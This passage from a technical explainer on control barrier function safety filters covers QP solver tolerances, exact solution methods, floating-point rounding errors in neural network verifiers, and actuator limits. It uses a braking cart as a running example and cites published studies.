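Less obviously, OSQP's relative term lets one large constraint value loosen the tolerance on all the others. Suppose the cart weighs 500 kg and the QP's variable is the force in newtons. At 4 m/s with h = 2, the filter must brake the cart at 1 m/s², which takes 500 N. The force-limit constraint then has a value of 500, so the default tolerance is 0.001 + 0.001 × 500 = 0.501. The same tolerance applies to the barrier condition, where it allows an error of about half a metre per second. With the force in kilonewtons, the largest constraint value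 is 2 and the tolerance is 0.003. The cart's tolerance tightens as it brakes less, but a drone that needs 500 N of thrust to hover would have the loose tolerance for its whole flight.

Bad scaling can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear problem of 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. Multiplying the variables by different constants gives an equivalent problem, so the best objective value should stay the same. With random factors of up to 10³ in either direction, the solver found the same value in 1,476 iterations, up from 1,022 for the original problem. With factors of up to 10⁷, it took 16,200 iterations and warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost immediately and returned "Infeasible or unbounded model".

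The choice of h can cause the same problem in a safety filter. In *SQ-CBF*, Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm whose filter represents the arm and the obstacles as superquadrics, a family of shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. Each shape has a formula that is negative inside, zero on the surface and positive outside, so earlier papers used it directly as a barrier function. But its value is not a distance. For a box with fairly sharp edges, the formula can contain a tenth power, so a point ten half-widths from the centre gets a value of about 10¹⁰.

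Zhao and colleagues recorded successful runs on a real arm, then recomputed the filter's QPs for the same motions with the superquadric formula. In a representative run, the formula's values ranged from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁷ and sometimes overflowed to infinity. Near 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in standard double-precision arithmetic are 16 apart, so a tolerance of 0.001 is meaningless there. On average, the solver found no solution for 27.3% of the QPs when the arm handed over an object and 51.9% when it carried one across a cluttered table. The solver found a solution every time when h was instead the signed distance (the distance between two shapes, negative if they overlap).

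The arm had passed through these states safely, so it was possible to avoid a collision from them. However, the superquadric formula never controlled the arm in this comparison, because it took 57 ms per pair of shapes and the filter had to run every 10 ms. The percentages therefore measure how often the solver failed. How many of those failures would have led to collisions depends on what the robot does when its filter has no answer.

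### An exact method with a separate check

A filter with a single barrier condition does not need an iterative solver if each input has its own lower and upper limit and the cost penalizes changes to each input separately. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives a method that solves this QP exactly in a fixed maximum number of steps. The barrier condition has the form p·u ≥ q, where the vector p gives the effect of each input on ḣ and the number q is the total effect required.

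The method first checks whether a solution exists. It sets each input to whichever of its limits helps most and calculates the total, M. A solution exists exactly when q ≤ M. For the cart at 4 m/s with h = 2, the condition is −2a ≥ 2. Full braking, a = −2, gives M = 4, so a solution exists.

If the proposed input falls short of q, the method moves all inputs towards their helpful limits together, controlled by a single number λ that grows from zero:

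u_i(λ) = u_nom,i + λp_i/w_i, cut off at the limits of input i.

Here w_i is the penalty for changing input i. As λ grows, the total p·u rises along straight segments, and its slope changes only when an input reaches or leaves a limit. With n inputs there are at most 2n slope changes, or n if the proposal was already within the limits. The method checks the segments in order until it finds the one on which the total reaches q, then solves one linear equation. If the cart's driver asks for a = 2, there is only one segment, and the answer is a = −1.

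Autenrieb and colleagues compared their method with MATLAB's QP solver on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 inputs, most of them deliberately close to the limit of solvability. The new method solved all 1,920 solvable problems and correctly identified all 640 unsolvable ones. MATLAB's interior-point algorithm failed on seven solvable problems, all with q almost equal to M, though its active-set algorithm solved every one. With 32 inputs, the new method took about 0.05 ms, a tenth of the time either MATLAB algorithm took.

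The method is exact only in exact arithmetic. On a computer, the worst answer in the benchmark missed its constraint by 5.6 × 10⁻¹², and a rounded calculation of p·u − q can come out positive when the true value is slightly negative. (Verified neural networks have a similar problem with rounding.) Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose a separate check with interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each result and rounds them outwards, so that the true value must lie between them. The check has three possible outcomes:

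- The input is certified feasible if the lower bounds on p·u − q and on its distance from every limit are all zero or above.
- The problem is certified infeasible if the upper bound on M − q is below zero, which means that even the most helpful input falls short.
- In all other cases the result is unresolved.

If the first candidate fails the check, the filter can try the most helpful input instead. The check may still be unresolved for a cart braking fully at h = 0, because full braking gives exactly the required total and the interval may contain zero. The designer then needs a fallback action for when the filter has no valid answer, and full braking is the obvious choice for the cart. The benchmark used ordinary rounded checks, so it did not measure how often a real filter would face an unresolved case.

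The certificate shows only that the input satisfies the inequality the filter received. It does not cover errors in the model or the measured state, a motor that fails to follow its command, or what happens before the next update. It also does not guarantee that the next QP will have a solution. In a flight simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues, all 2,200 QPs had solutions, and the aircraft was within its angle limit at every recorded instant, 0.01 s apart. They note that this does not prove it stayed within the limit between those instants.

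A single number λ is not enough when there are several barrier conditions. The method in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) starts with the conditions that the proposed input violates and computes the smallest change to the input that satisfies them with equality. Two quick checks show whether this is the exact answer. If it isn't, the method tries every set of conditions that could be binding, with at most as many conditions in a set as there are inputs. That is 56 sets for two inputs and ten conditions, but more than two trillion for an arm with seven joints and 200 conditions, so large filters still need an iterative solver or a more efficient search.

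### Solvers cut off by a time limit

A filter that runs 100 times a second has at most 10 ms for each QP. By default, OSQP stops after 4,000 iterations or 10¹⁰ seconds, whichever comes first. A designer who needs an answer on time has to set a much shorter time limit and decide what the filter does when the solver reaches it.

The solver still returns numbers when it stops early. Clarabel's documentation calls them a "best guess" and does not guarantee how closely they satisfy the constraints. OSQP's *Status values and errors* lists separate codes for the iteration limit, the time limit and "solved inaccurate", which means the answer meets only tolerances ten times looser than the ones set. For the cart, a 1 mm tolerance becomes 1 cm. According to MathWorks, MATLAB's solver can also stop outside its constraint tolerance because its last step was too small. The calling program has to check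 the status code each time. If it sends the numbers to the motors regardless of the code, the bound −ε/α no longer applies.

Some filters stop early by design. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a neural network whose layers run a fixed number of iterations of a QP solver, for example ten. Trial-and-error training sets the QP's constraints, so the designer can build the filter without a model of the system. Yin and colleagues also give a condition under which a trained filter keeps a linear system safe at every step, whatever input the other controller proposes.

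The proof of that condition assumes that the QP reaches its exact optimum. Yin and colleagues say users can ensure this by running the solver to convergence in deployment. But the filter needs little computation partly because it stops after a few iterations, and a network that stops after ten may return a different input from the one in the proof. Their tests recorded no violations in any setting, including a simulated cart balancing a pole for 100 episodes of 300 steps per setting. This is good evidence about the network as tested, but the certificate still doesn't cover unconverged answers.

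In the same tests, a conventional filter based on a model of the system "failed" at the highest noise level because OSQP returned "infeasible". That could mean that no safe action was left, which Yin and colleagues consider likely, or that the solver had numerical trouble. OSQP's infeasibility test has its own tolerance, 10⁻⁴ by default, so the "infeasible" result alone is not enough to tell which happened.

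### Tightening the constraint by the tolerance

A designer can compensate for a known tolerance by asking the solver for slightly more than the proof needs:

ḣ ≥ −αh + ε.

If the solver's condition is tightened by ε, an answer that falls short by at most ε still satisfies the original condition. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea for errors in their approximation of the shapes. Their computed ḣ was off by up to about 1.7 mm/s and they used α = 2 per second, so, with a tiny error in the distance itself, they needed an extra margin of about 0.84 mm. They took the error from recorded configurations, and a larger error in other configurations would exceed the margin.

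The tightened filter gives up some space near the boundary, keeping the cart 1 mm short of the wall when the solver's answer is exact. Below h = ε/α, the designer again has to add full braking as a separate rule, as with the margin for slow updates. The value of ε must also cover the error in the worst answer the program accepts, so the margin has to be ten times larger if the program accepts "solved inaccurate". The designer also needs an upper bound on every constraint value unless OSQP's relative term is set to zero.

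A smaller tolerance needs a smaller margin but more computation. Gurobi allows values down to 10⁻⁹, but its *FeasibilityTol* page says that a tighter setting can sometimes lead to many more iterations on difficult problems. With a fixed time limit, the solver can then be cut off early more often. OSQP has an optional step called polishing, off by default, which guesses which constraints are binding and solves one more set of linear equations. The answer is highly accurate if the guess is right, but otherwise OSQP returns the answer it already had, so the designer can't rely on polishing alone to justify a smaller margin.

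## Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Computers round nearly every result, even when a program's method is exact. This hardly matters for the cart's filter, because in double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, a distance of 10 m is off by at most about 10⁻¹⁵ m. Rounding matters more for proofs about neural networks, because they cover every input in a region, and an attacker can search that region for an input where a tiny error changes the outcome.

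Suppose the cart recognises the wall with a camera and a neural network that labels each image "wall" or "clear". The network computes a score for each label and picks the higher one. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can sometimes flip the label. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to rule this out near a given image x. It proves that

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

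where m is the margin, the score of x's label minus the highest other score, and ε is the distance the proof covers. The distance can be the largest change in any pixel or the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. The proof does not show that the label is right, only that nothing within ε of x gets a different one.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it also certifies every true one. Incomplete verifiers use conservative bounds, which are faster to compute but leave some cases undecided. Nearly all verifiers of both kinds analyze a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits.

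### The order of addition

Double precision has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only every second one from there to 2⁵⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the effect with a sum of three numbers. If the computer rounds downwards,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In the first line, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, so rounding removes the 1. Exact addition gives 1 in either order. This property is called associativity, and floating-point addition lacks it. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

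Each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products. One processor core may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum into parts and then adds the parts together. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes at once. On some systems it varies from run to run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a standard file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail to determine how such sums are computed. Two machines can therefore load the same file and compute slightly different scores.

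### Counterexamples at the edge of the certified region

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to refute results from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi. They trained one small network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They took a test image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until it only just passed, so that lowering the brightness by less than another ten-millionth made it fail. They then had the verifier find the image with the smallest margin within the allowed distance, which was almost zero, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to try to flip the label.

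They tried this with 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the network, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 for digits and 66 for photographs. Each implementation failed at least eight times. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found counterexamples without altering the original test images. They began with linear classifiers, which label an image by the sign of w·x + b. Here a formula gives the exact distance from x to the nearest image with a different label:

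R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The attack moves the image by R straight towards the boundary and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For one image of a digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed R was 333.6087764918925, but a change of length 333.6087764918924 flipped the label from 1 to 0.

But rounding also affects the computed length of the change to an image. When Jin and colleagues computed it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of test images, depending on which two digits the classifier had to tell apart. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the certified radius R, the highest rate was 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no counterexamples. Many of the apparent counterexamples may therefore have been just outside the certified radius.

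For neural networks they used only the looser criterion. They found an image with a different label, then tested whether a verifier would certify the original image up to exactly the distance between the two. β-CROWN, an incomplete verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron. A verifier based on Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons, although Gurobi's stopping tolerance may explain some of these.

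These searches were all at the edge of what a verifier can certify, where the true margin is close to zero and a tiny error determines the label. Cautious bounds help in such cases. Jia and Rinard found that CROWN, another incomplete verifier, certified 29 of their 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions.

Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a constant from every certified radius R is not safe in general, whatever the constant. They give a linear classifier with extreme weights in which the error in R reached about 1,000. By their formula, though, R was above 10¹⁶ in that example, so reducing it by one part in a billion would have been more than enough. A percentage reduction works less well for a network whose scores contain large rounding errors, because counterexamples can lie well inside the certified region, and a slightly smaller region would still contain them.

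When a network's output is very close to the limit set by a property, it can be unclear whether an input is a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, describes counterexamples that produced different outputs on different hardware. The organisers therefore published one set of results with a strict check and another with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the rules now allow no tolerance on the input. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample that fails the output check only by a rounding error, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise tools that certified the same property. They fix the software version and the platform, so the verdict is reproducible in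 the contest but not valid for every implementation.

Jin and colleagues propose computing R with interval arithmetic, as Autenrieb and colleagues do in their check, and reporting the lower end of the interval. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero, even under the looser criterion. They did not test it on neural networks.

### Networks that change with the machine

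Interval arithmetic always gives an interval that contains the exact value of a sum, but Szász and colleagues show that the interval is only certain to contain the deployed network's value if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512, and since every intermediate result is exact, the verifier's interval is [512, 512]. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones loses each 1 to rounding, even with the usual rounding to the nearest number. After adding −2⁵³ it ends at 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

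They turned this into an attack by hiding such sums in a digit classifier. The network is 98.11% accurate when the sum has its expected value, but any other value activates a hidden mechanism that changes the labels and reduces accuracy to 0.11%. The image doesn't have to change, because the machine running the network triggers the mechanism. They built one kind of network that reacts to number precision and three that react to the order of addition, then ran those three in eight environments that combined two libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 test images.

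| Trigger in the network | Environments where it changed the labels | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | whichever precision the attacker chose | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In the PyTorch library on a GPU, the easiest network was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. If a team tested it in batches and deployed it on a camera that sends one image at a time, the network would get almost every image wrong.

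The hardest network behaved correctly in all eight environments, so its row shows a gap in the verifiers' coverage, not an observed failure. Ordinary training would not produce weights like these. But the precision attack worked every time, and none of the ten verifier configurations detected it. Szász and colleagues offer no fix, but they expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the machine, ideally a fixed and known order of operations.

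### A certifier that computes exactly

Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own calculations. Some certifiers work with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. They certify an image if

m(x) > Lε.

If the cart's network gives an image a margin of 2 and L is 5, the check succeeds for ε = 0.3, because no change of that size can reduce the margin by more than 1.5. If L is too low, the certificate may be false.

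In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found an extreme case in a certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. They gave it a toy network with one input and two weights, t and −t, where t ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ is the smallest number that single precision stores with full accuracy. The network outputs the scores tx and −tx, so positive inputs get one label and negative inputs the other. The correct L is 2t, which is tiny, as are the margins between the scores. The certifier computed L = 0, probably because t squared rounds to zero, and so certified every output at every distance. For example, it would certify the input 1 for changes of up to 1,000, although the input −1 has the other label. Tobler and colleagues call the network "highly non-robust", since a tiny change to an input near zero can change its label, even though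 the scores hardly move.

Their own certifier avoids this by computing with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that its L is never too low. For the toy network, it computes an L of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far above the correct value but safe. It does not certify the output at zero. On three image classifiers, it certified at most 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the unverified program.

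The main drawback is the time needed to compute L, which was 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. This is done only once per network, and certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof still describes the network itself in real-number arithmetic.

### Ordinary images and altered weights

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) investigated whether that gap matters. A Lipschitz constant usually overstates how quickly the margin can fall, and this overestimate might have been large enough to absorb the rounding errors. Murray ran three searches against the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, with networks running in single precision.

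The first search could start from any point close to a decision boundary. It found 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks, but at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than the usual certified distances of 0.141 to 0.3. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

The second search used unaltered test images at the usual distances and allowed only whole pixel values from 0 to 255. It found no counterexamples. It could have missed some, but Murray argues that few are likely because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

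For the third search, Murray changed the weights. In the digit classifier, the change added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the addition and subtraction almost cancel, and L stays the same. But single-precision numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the small signal that remains after the subtraction.

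The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network labeled differently. With similar changes, the counts were 204 (2.5% of certified images) for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 network. These counterexamples involve ordinary images at ordinary distances, so slightly reducing the certified radius would not remove them.

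A company that trains its own network and runs it in single precision could reasonably treat rounding as negligible for natural inputs. The second search supports this, as does the fact that the earlier counterexamples relied on darkened images, specially chosen distances or deliberately built networks. If the company's tests found that several in a thousand certified images changed label under small perturbations, rounding would probably not be the cause.

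Still, the certificate covered every image in the region, and one counterexample makes it false. This matters when someone else chooses the inputs or supplies the weights, as when a user downloads a network and runs a verifier to decide whether to trust it. The exact certifier computes the same L for Murray's original and altered networks and certifies nearly the same images, so the user cannot tell from its output which network has the large rounding errors. Low precision is also a reason for caution, even without an attacker, because the smallest counterexamples in half precision were thousands of times larger than in single precision.

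### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's repair is to put the rounding error into the check. A better Lipschitz constant cannot do this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check keeps the L of the real-number network and requires

m̂(x) > Lε + E₁ + E₂

where m̂ is the margin that the deployed network computes, E₁ limits its rounding error at x, and E₂ limits the rounding error at every image within ε of x. The true margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E₁. Moving to another image in the region lowers it by at most Lε, and rounding there lowers the computed margin by at most E₂. What remains is still positive, so the label cannot change. In the cart's example, with a margin of 2 and Lε = 1.5, the two error terms together must stay below 0.5.

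The certifier builds up these error terms layer by layer. It multiplies the error from earlier layers by the most that the next layer can amplify it, then adds that layer's own rounding error. For a sum of n products, that new error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute values

with u = 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the factor is about 0.005%. This limit holds for any order of addition, so the certifier need not know how a library splits the sum. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

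The stricter check certifies fewer images. Murray recovers some of them by also running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring how far the single-precision values deviate. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

| Task | Ignoring rounding in the network | Worst-case rounding | Rounding limits from measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
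| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the certified distance, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The network that sorts characters into 62 classes has the same hidden layers but loses only about one percentage point.

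Murray's certifier rejected every counterexample from the three searches, and it certified nothing at the usual distances on the altered networks. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input, and the 19-hour calculation for CIFAR-10 now takes about 20 seconds. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The theory also doesn't cover some specialised hardware operations. In half precision, the error terms are so large that the program certifies nothing.

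Other verifiers that account for rounding can lose far more certified inputs. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, which adds an allowance for rounding to each product it analyses. In single precision, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its correctly classified and certified digits, but only 1.3% to 70% of such images in the four other tasks, even in a version that undercounted the rounding. Another approach is to translate the network into C and verify that program, but Murray notes that the tools for this still handle only small networks and solve few of the problems in a recent benchmark.

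Engineers can also run the network with libraries that always add in the same order. This makes its results reproducible, though according to *TAO* (2025) these libraries reduce speed and require engineering effort. The verifier must then follow the same order. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for networks in the proof language Lean, lets the user choose between an exact, bit-by-bit model of single precision and a simpler model of its rounding. The theorem then includes the chosen arithmetic as an explicit assumption.

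Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding error by restricting the network to coarser numbers. If every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. The deployed network then computes exactly what the verifier analysed, but it has to be trained with the coarser numbers, which researchers had studied much less than training with ordinary ones.

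## Actuator limits missing from the proof

A filter can compute the right command and still fail to stop the cart, because brakes and motors do not always carry out a command as given. They have a maximum force, take time to reach it, and may respond late. A proof that ignores these limits doesn't cover the real cart, even if the arithmetic is precise and the updates are fast.

The gap often comes from the definition of a control barrier function. Under the definition given earlier, some allowed input must meet the barrier condition. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, state a common version in which the input can be any real number or vector of real numbers. This makes the condition much easier to meet because, wherever the input affects ḣ, a large enough input makes ḣ as large as necessary. The designer only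 has to check the states where the input has no effect. The resulting filter may command 50 m/s² from brakes that can deliver only 2 m/s². Kim warns that pretending inputs are unlimited makes the condition look achievable but produces controllers that demand physically impossible forces.

### Brakes weaker than the proof assumes

When a command exceeds what an actuator can deliver, the hardware clips it to the maximum, which is called saturation. Suppose the cart's proof assumes braking at 2 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s². The cart is moving at 2 m/s when h reaches zero, 1 m from the wall. It needs 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1.6 × 1) ≈ 0.89 m/s.

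Under full braking, ḣ = −v(1 + a/b) should be zero. With a = −1.6 and b = 2, it is −0.2v, so h falls by 20 cm for every metre the cart travels. Faster updates do not help, because the command was correct and on time.

A QP filter brakes more gradually, so it can tolerate some weakness in the brakes. It first commands more than the brakes' limit of 1.6 m/s² when αh drops below 0.2v. The cart can still stop in time if its speed at that moment is at most 3.2/α, which is 3.2 m/s for α = 1 per second and 0.64 m/s for α = 5. If a driver approaches at 2 m/s and leaves all braking to the filter, the cart stops in time with α = 1 but hits the wall with α = 5.

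### Size, rate and delay

Saturation limits the size of an input, a rate limit restricts how fast it can change, and a delay is the time between a command and its effect. The table shows how far past the wall the cart would need to go to stop if it coasts until h = 0 and the filter then commands full braking.

| What the proof leaves out | Overshoot from 2 m/s | Overshoot from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
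| The brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² at most | 25 cm | 100 cm |
| The brakes take 0.2 s to build up steadily to 2 m/s² | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| The brakes respond 0.1 s late | 20 cm | 40 cm |

Doubling the speed quadruples the overshoot from weak brakes but only doubles the other two.

Clipping a command in software keeps its size within the limit, but its rate of change can still be unrealistic. In *Input-Constrained Active Disturbance Rejection Control for AUVs*, a 2026 paper on underwater vehicles, a simulated vehicle started 5 m from its target, so the commanded force immediately exceeded the 40 N limit. The clipped force's rate of change jumped too abruptly for any real thruster to follow. Smoothing the command before clipping didn't help because clipping brought the jumps back, but smoothing after clipping removed them. Smoothing after clipping also makes the force lag behind the command, so a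 safety proof has to include the smoothing.

If the designer knows the delay, the filter can allow for it. Singletary and colleagues store the commands that have not yet taken effect and use a model to predict the state when the next command will act. The filter then applies the barrier condition to that predicted state. With a delay of 0.1 s, a cart coasting at 2 m/s would start braking 1.2 m from the wall. Their theorem requires an accurate model, or at least a known bound on the prediction error. In their simulation, a Segway had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The ordinary filter kept it there at 40 updates a second, but not with a delay of 30 ms.

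A delay can also make the input limit harder to respect. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, point out that a late response often has to be larger, so the controller may violate both the safety constraint and the input limit. They combine prediction with a formula for checking whether both can be satisfied, and demonstrate the method on a simulated cruise control.

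### Can any allowed input meet the condition?

Whether the actuators are strong enough at a given state is easy to test. The exact solver of Autenrieb and colleagues begins with this test: some allowed input meets a barrier condition p·u ≥ q exactly when q is at most M, the largest total effect that the actuators can produce. If each input u_i can take any value between u_min,i and u_max,i, then

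M = the sum over all i of max(p_i u_min,i, p_i u_max,i).

For the cart, the barrier condition is −(v/2)a ≥ v − αh. With a between −1.6 and 2 m/s², the left side is at most 0.8v, so the cart can meet the condition only when αh ≥ 0.2v. At 2 m/s and h = 0, the left side must be at least 2 but can reach only 1.6. With the full 2 m/s² of braking, the cart could meet the condition at every h ≥ 0.

The same test can handle rate limits. Autenrieb and colleagues narrow each input's range to the values it can reach by the next update. If the coasting cart can change its acceleration at up to 10 m/s³ and the filter updates every 0.1 s, the next acceleration must be between −1 and 1 m/s². At 2 m/s with h = 0.5 m and α = 1, the filter requires 1.5 m/s² of braking, which is within the size limit but cannot be reached by the next update.

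In some states, the actuator may be only just strong enough to meet the safety condition. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, a 2026 simulation study, used one motor to keep both position and pitch within limits. At the tightest moment, safety required a torque of at least 1.1727 N·m and the motor's limit was 1.18 N·m, so a motor 1% weaker could not have met the condition.

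Passing the test now also does not guarantee passing it later. Suppose the cart with 1.6 m/s² brakes is moving at 6 m/s, 11 m from the wall. With the original h = d − v²/4, h is 2, and with α = 1 the test requires braking at only about 1.33 m/s². But the cart needs 11.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. Under full braking from this point, it still passes the test for almost 6 m before failing.

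Kim found the same problem in simulation. A robot with its acceleration limited to 5 m/s² had to cross a space with ten round obstacles. Its QP required only that the predicted position 0.02 s ahead be clear of obstacles. The QP had a solution throughout, but the robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its speed limit.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

To guarantee that the filter always has a solution, the designer needs a set of states in which every state passes the test and the condition keeps the system inside the set. Kim calls a smooth function h a "candidate" if it is nonnegative only at states that are safe at that instant. A candidate becomes a valid control barrier function when someone shows that, at every state with h ≥ 0, some input within the real actuator limits meets the barrier condition.

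For the cart, h = d − v²/4 is a valid barrier function if the brakes deliver 2 m/s², but only a candidate if they deliver 1.6 m/s². For the weaker brakes, h = d − v²/3.2 is valid, but it requires a cart moving at 2 m/s to start braking 1.25 m from the wall instead of 1 m.

With the physics and actuators fixed, a designer whose candidate fails can choose a different h, lower α, or restrict the claim to certain states, for example by setting a speed limit. Kim tested the last two options with the same robot, still limited to 5 m/s². The robot's input is its acceleration, which affects its distance to an obstacle only through its speed, so a barrier condition on distance alone doesn't contain the input. Kim therefore used a high-order barrier function, which defines a second function ψ = ḣ + α₁h and requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials that ended in a collision.

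| α₁ = α₂ | Speed limit 1 m/s | Speed limit 3 m/s | Speed limit 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

The QP had no solution in 8% of trials or fewer in every setting, so an engineer watching only for solver failures would have missed most of the problems. Kim also notes that collisions show a setting is invalid under the tested conditions, but the absence of collisions does not prove it valid.

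For linear systems with flat-sided constraints, a linear program can check whether any state in the set the design treats as acceptable would require an input beyond the actuator limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with inputs limited to between −2 and 2. One constraint required an input of at least 2.6 at position 2 and velocity −2.8, which the design treated as an acceptable state. Mousavi and colleagues made the set smaller by lowering two of the α values, and showed that the filter would then always have a solution if the remaining values were equal and at least 7/19. They also identify cases where no choice of these remaining values helps, so the designer has to change something else.

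High-order conditions also amplify measurement noise, because they depend on derivatives of the measurements. According to *The Space-Time Transform*, a 2026 paper on barrier functions, the amplification grows with the noise frequency to the power n, where n is the number of differentiations needed before the input appears. The analysis covers n of 3 or more. For n = 3, doubling the frequency makes the amplification eight times larger, so a small measurement error can drive an actuator to its limit.

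### Finding states that the actuators can keep safe

Reachability methods, like the grid-based one that Borquez used for a car, find every state from which the actuators can keep the system safe, apart from numerical error. For the cart, these are the states where d ≥ v²/3.2.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points and a car with six state variables needs a trillion. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) avoids the grid by training a neural network on recorded runs. In the paper's experiments, this method had substantially fewer violations than other learned methods. However, its safety theorem covers only one step at a time and assumes the network has no learning errors.

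*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) uses formulas to construct a smaller set inside the safe set. Its simplest example is a system with ẋ = x + u, an input between −1 and 1, and the constraint x ≤ 2. At x = 2, x grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the input, so the system must leave the safe set. It must also leave from any state between 1 and 2, though it can take longer.

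Their method starts with h = 2 − x and defines a new function from the least helpful input:

b₁(x) = the smallest value of ḣ + kh over all allowed inputs = −x − 1 + k(2 − x).

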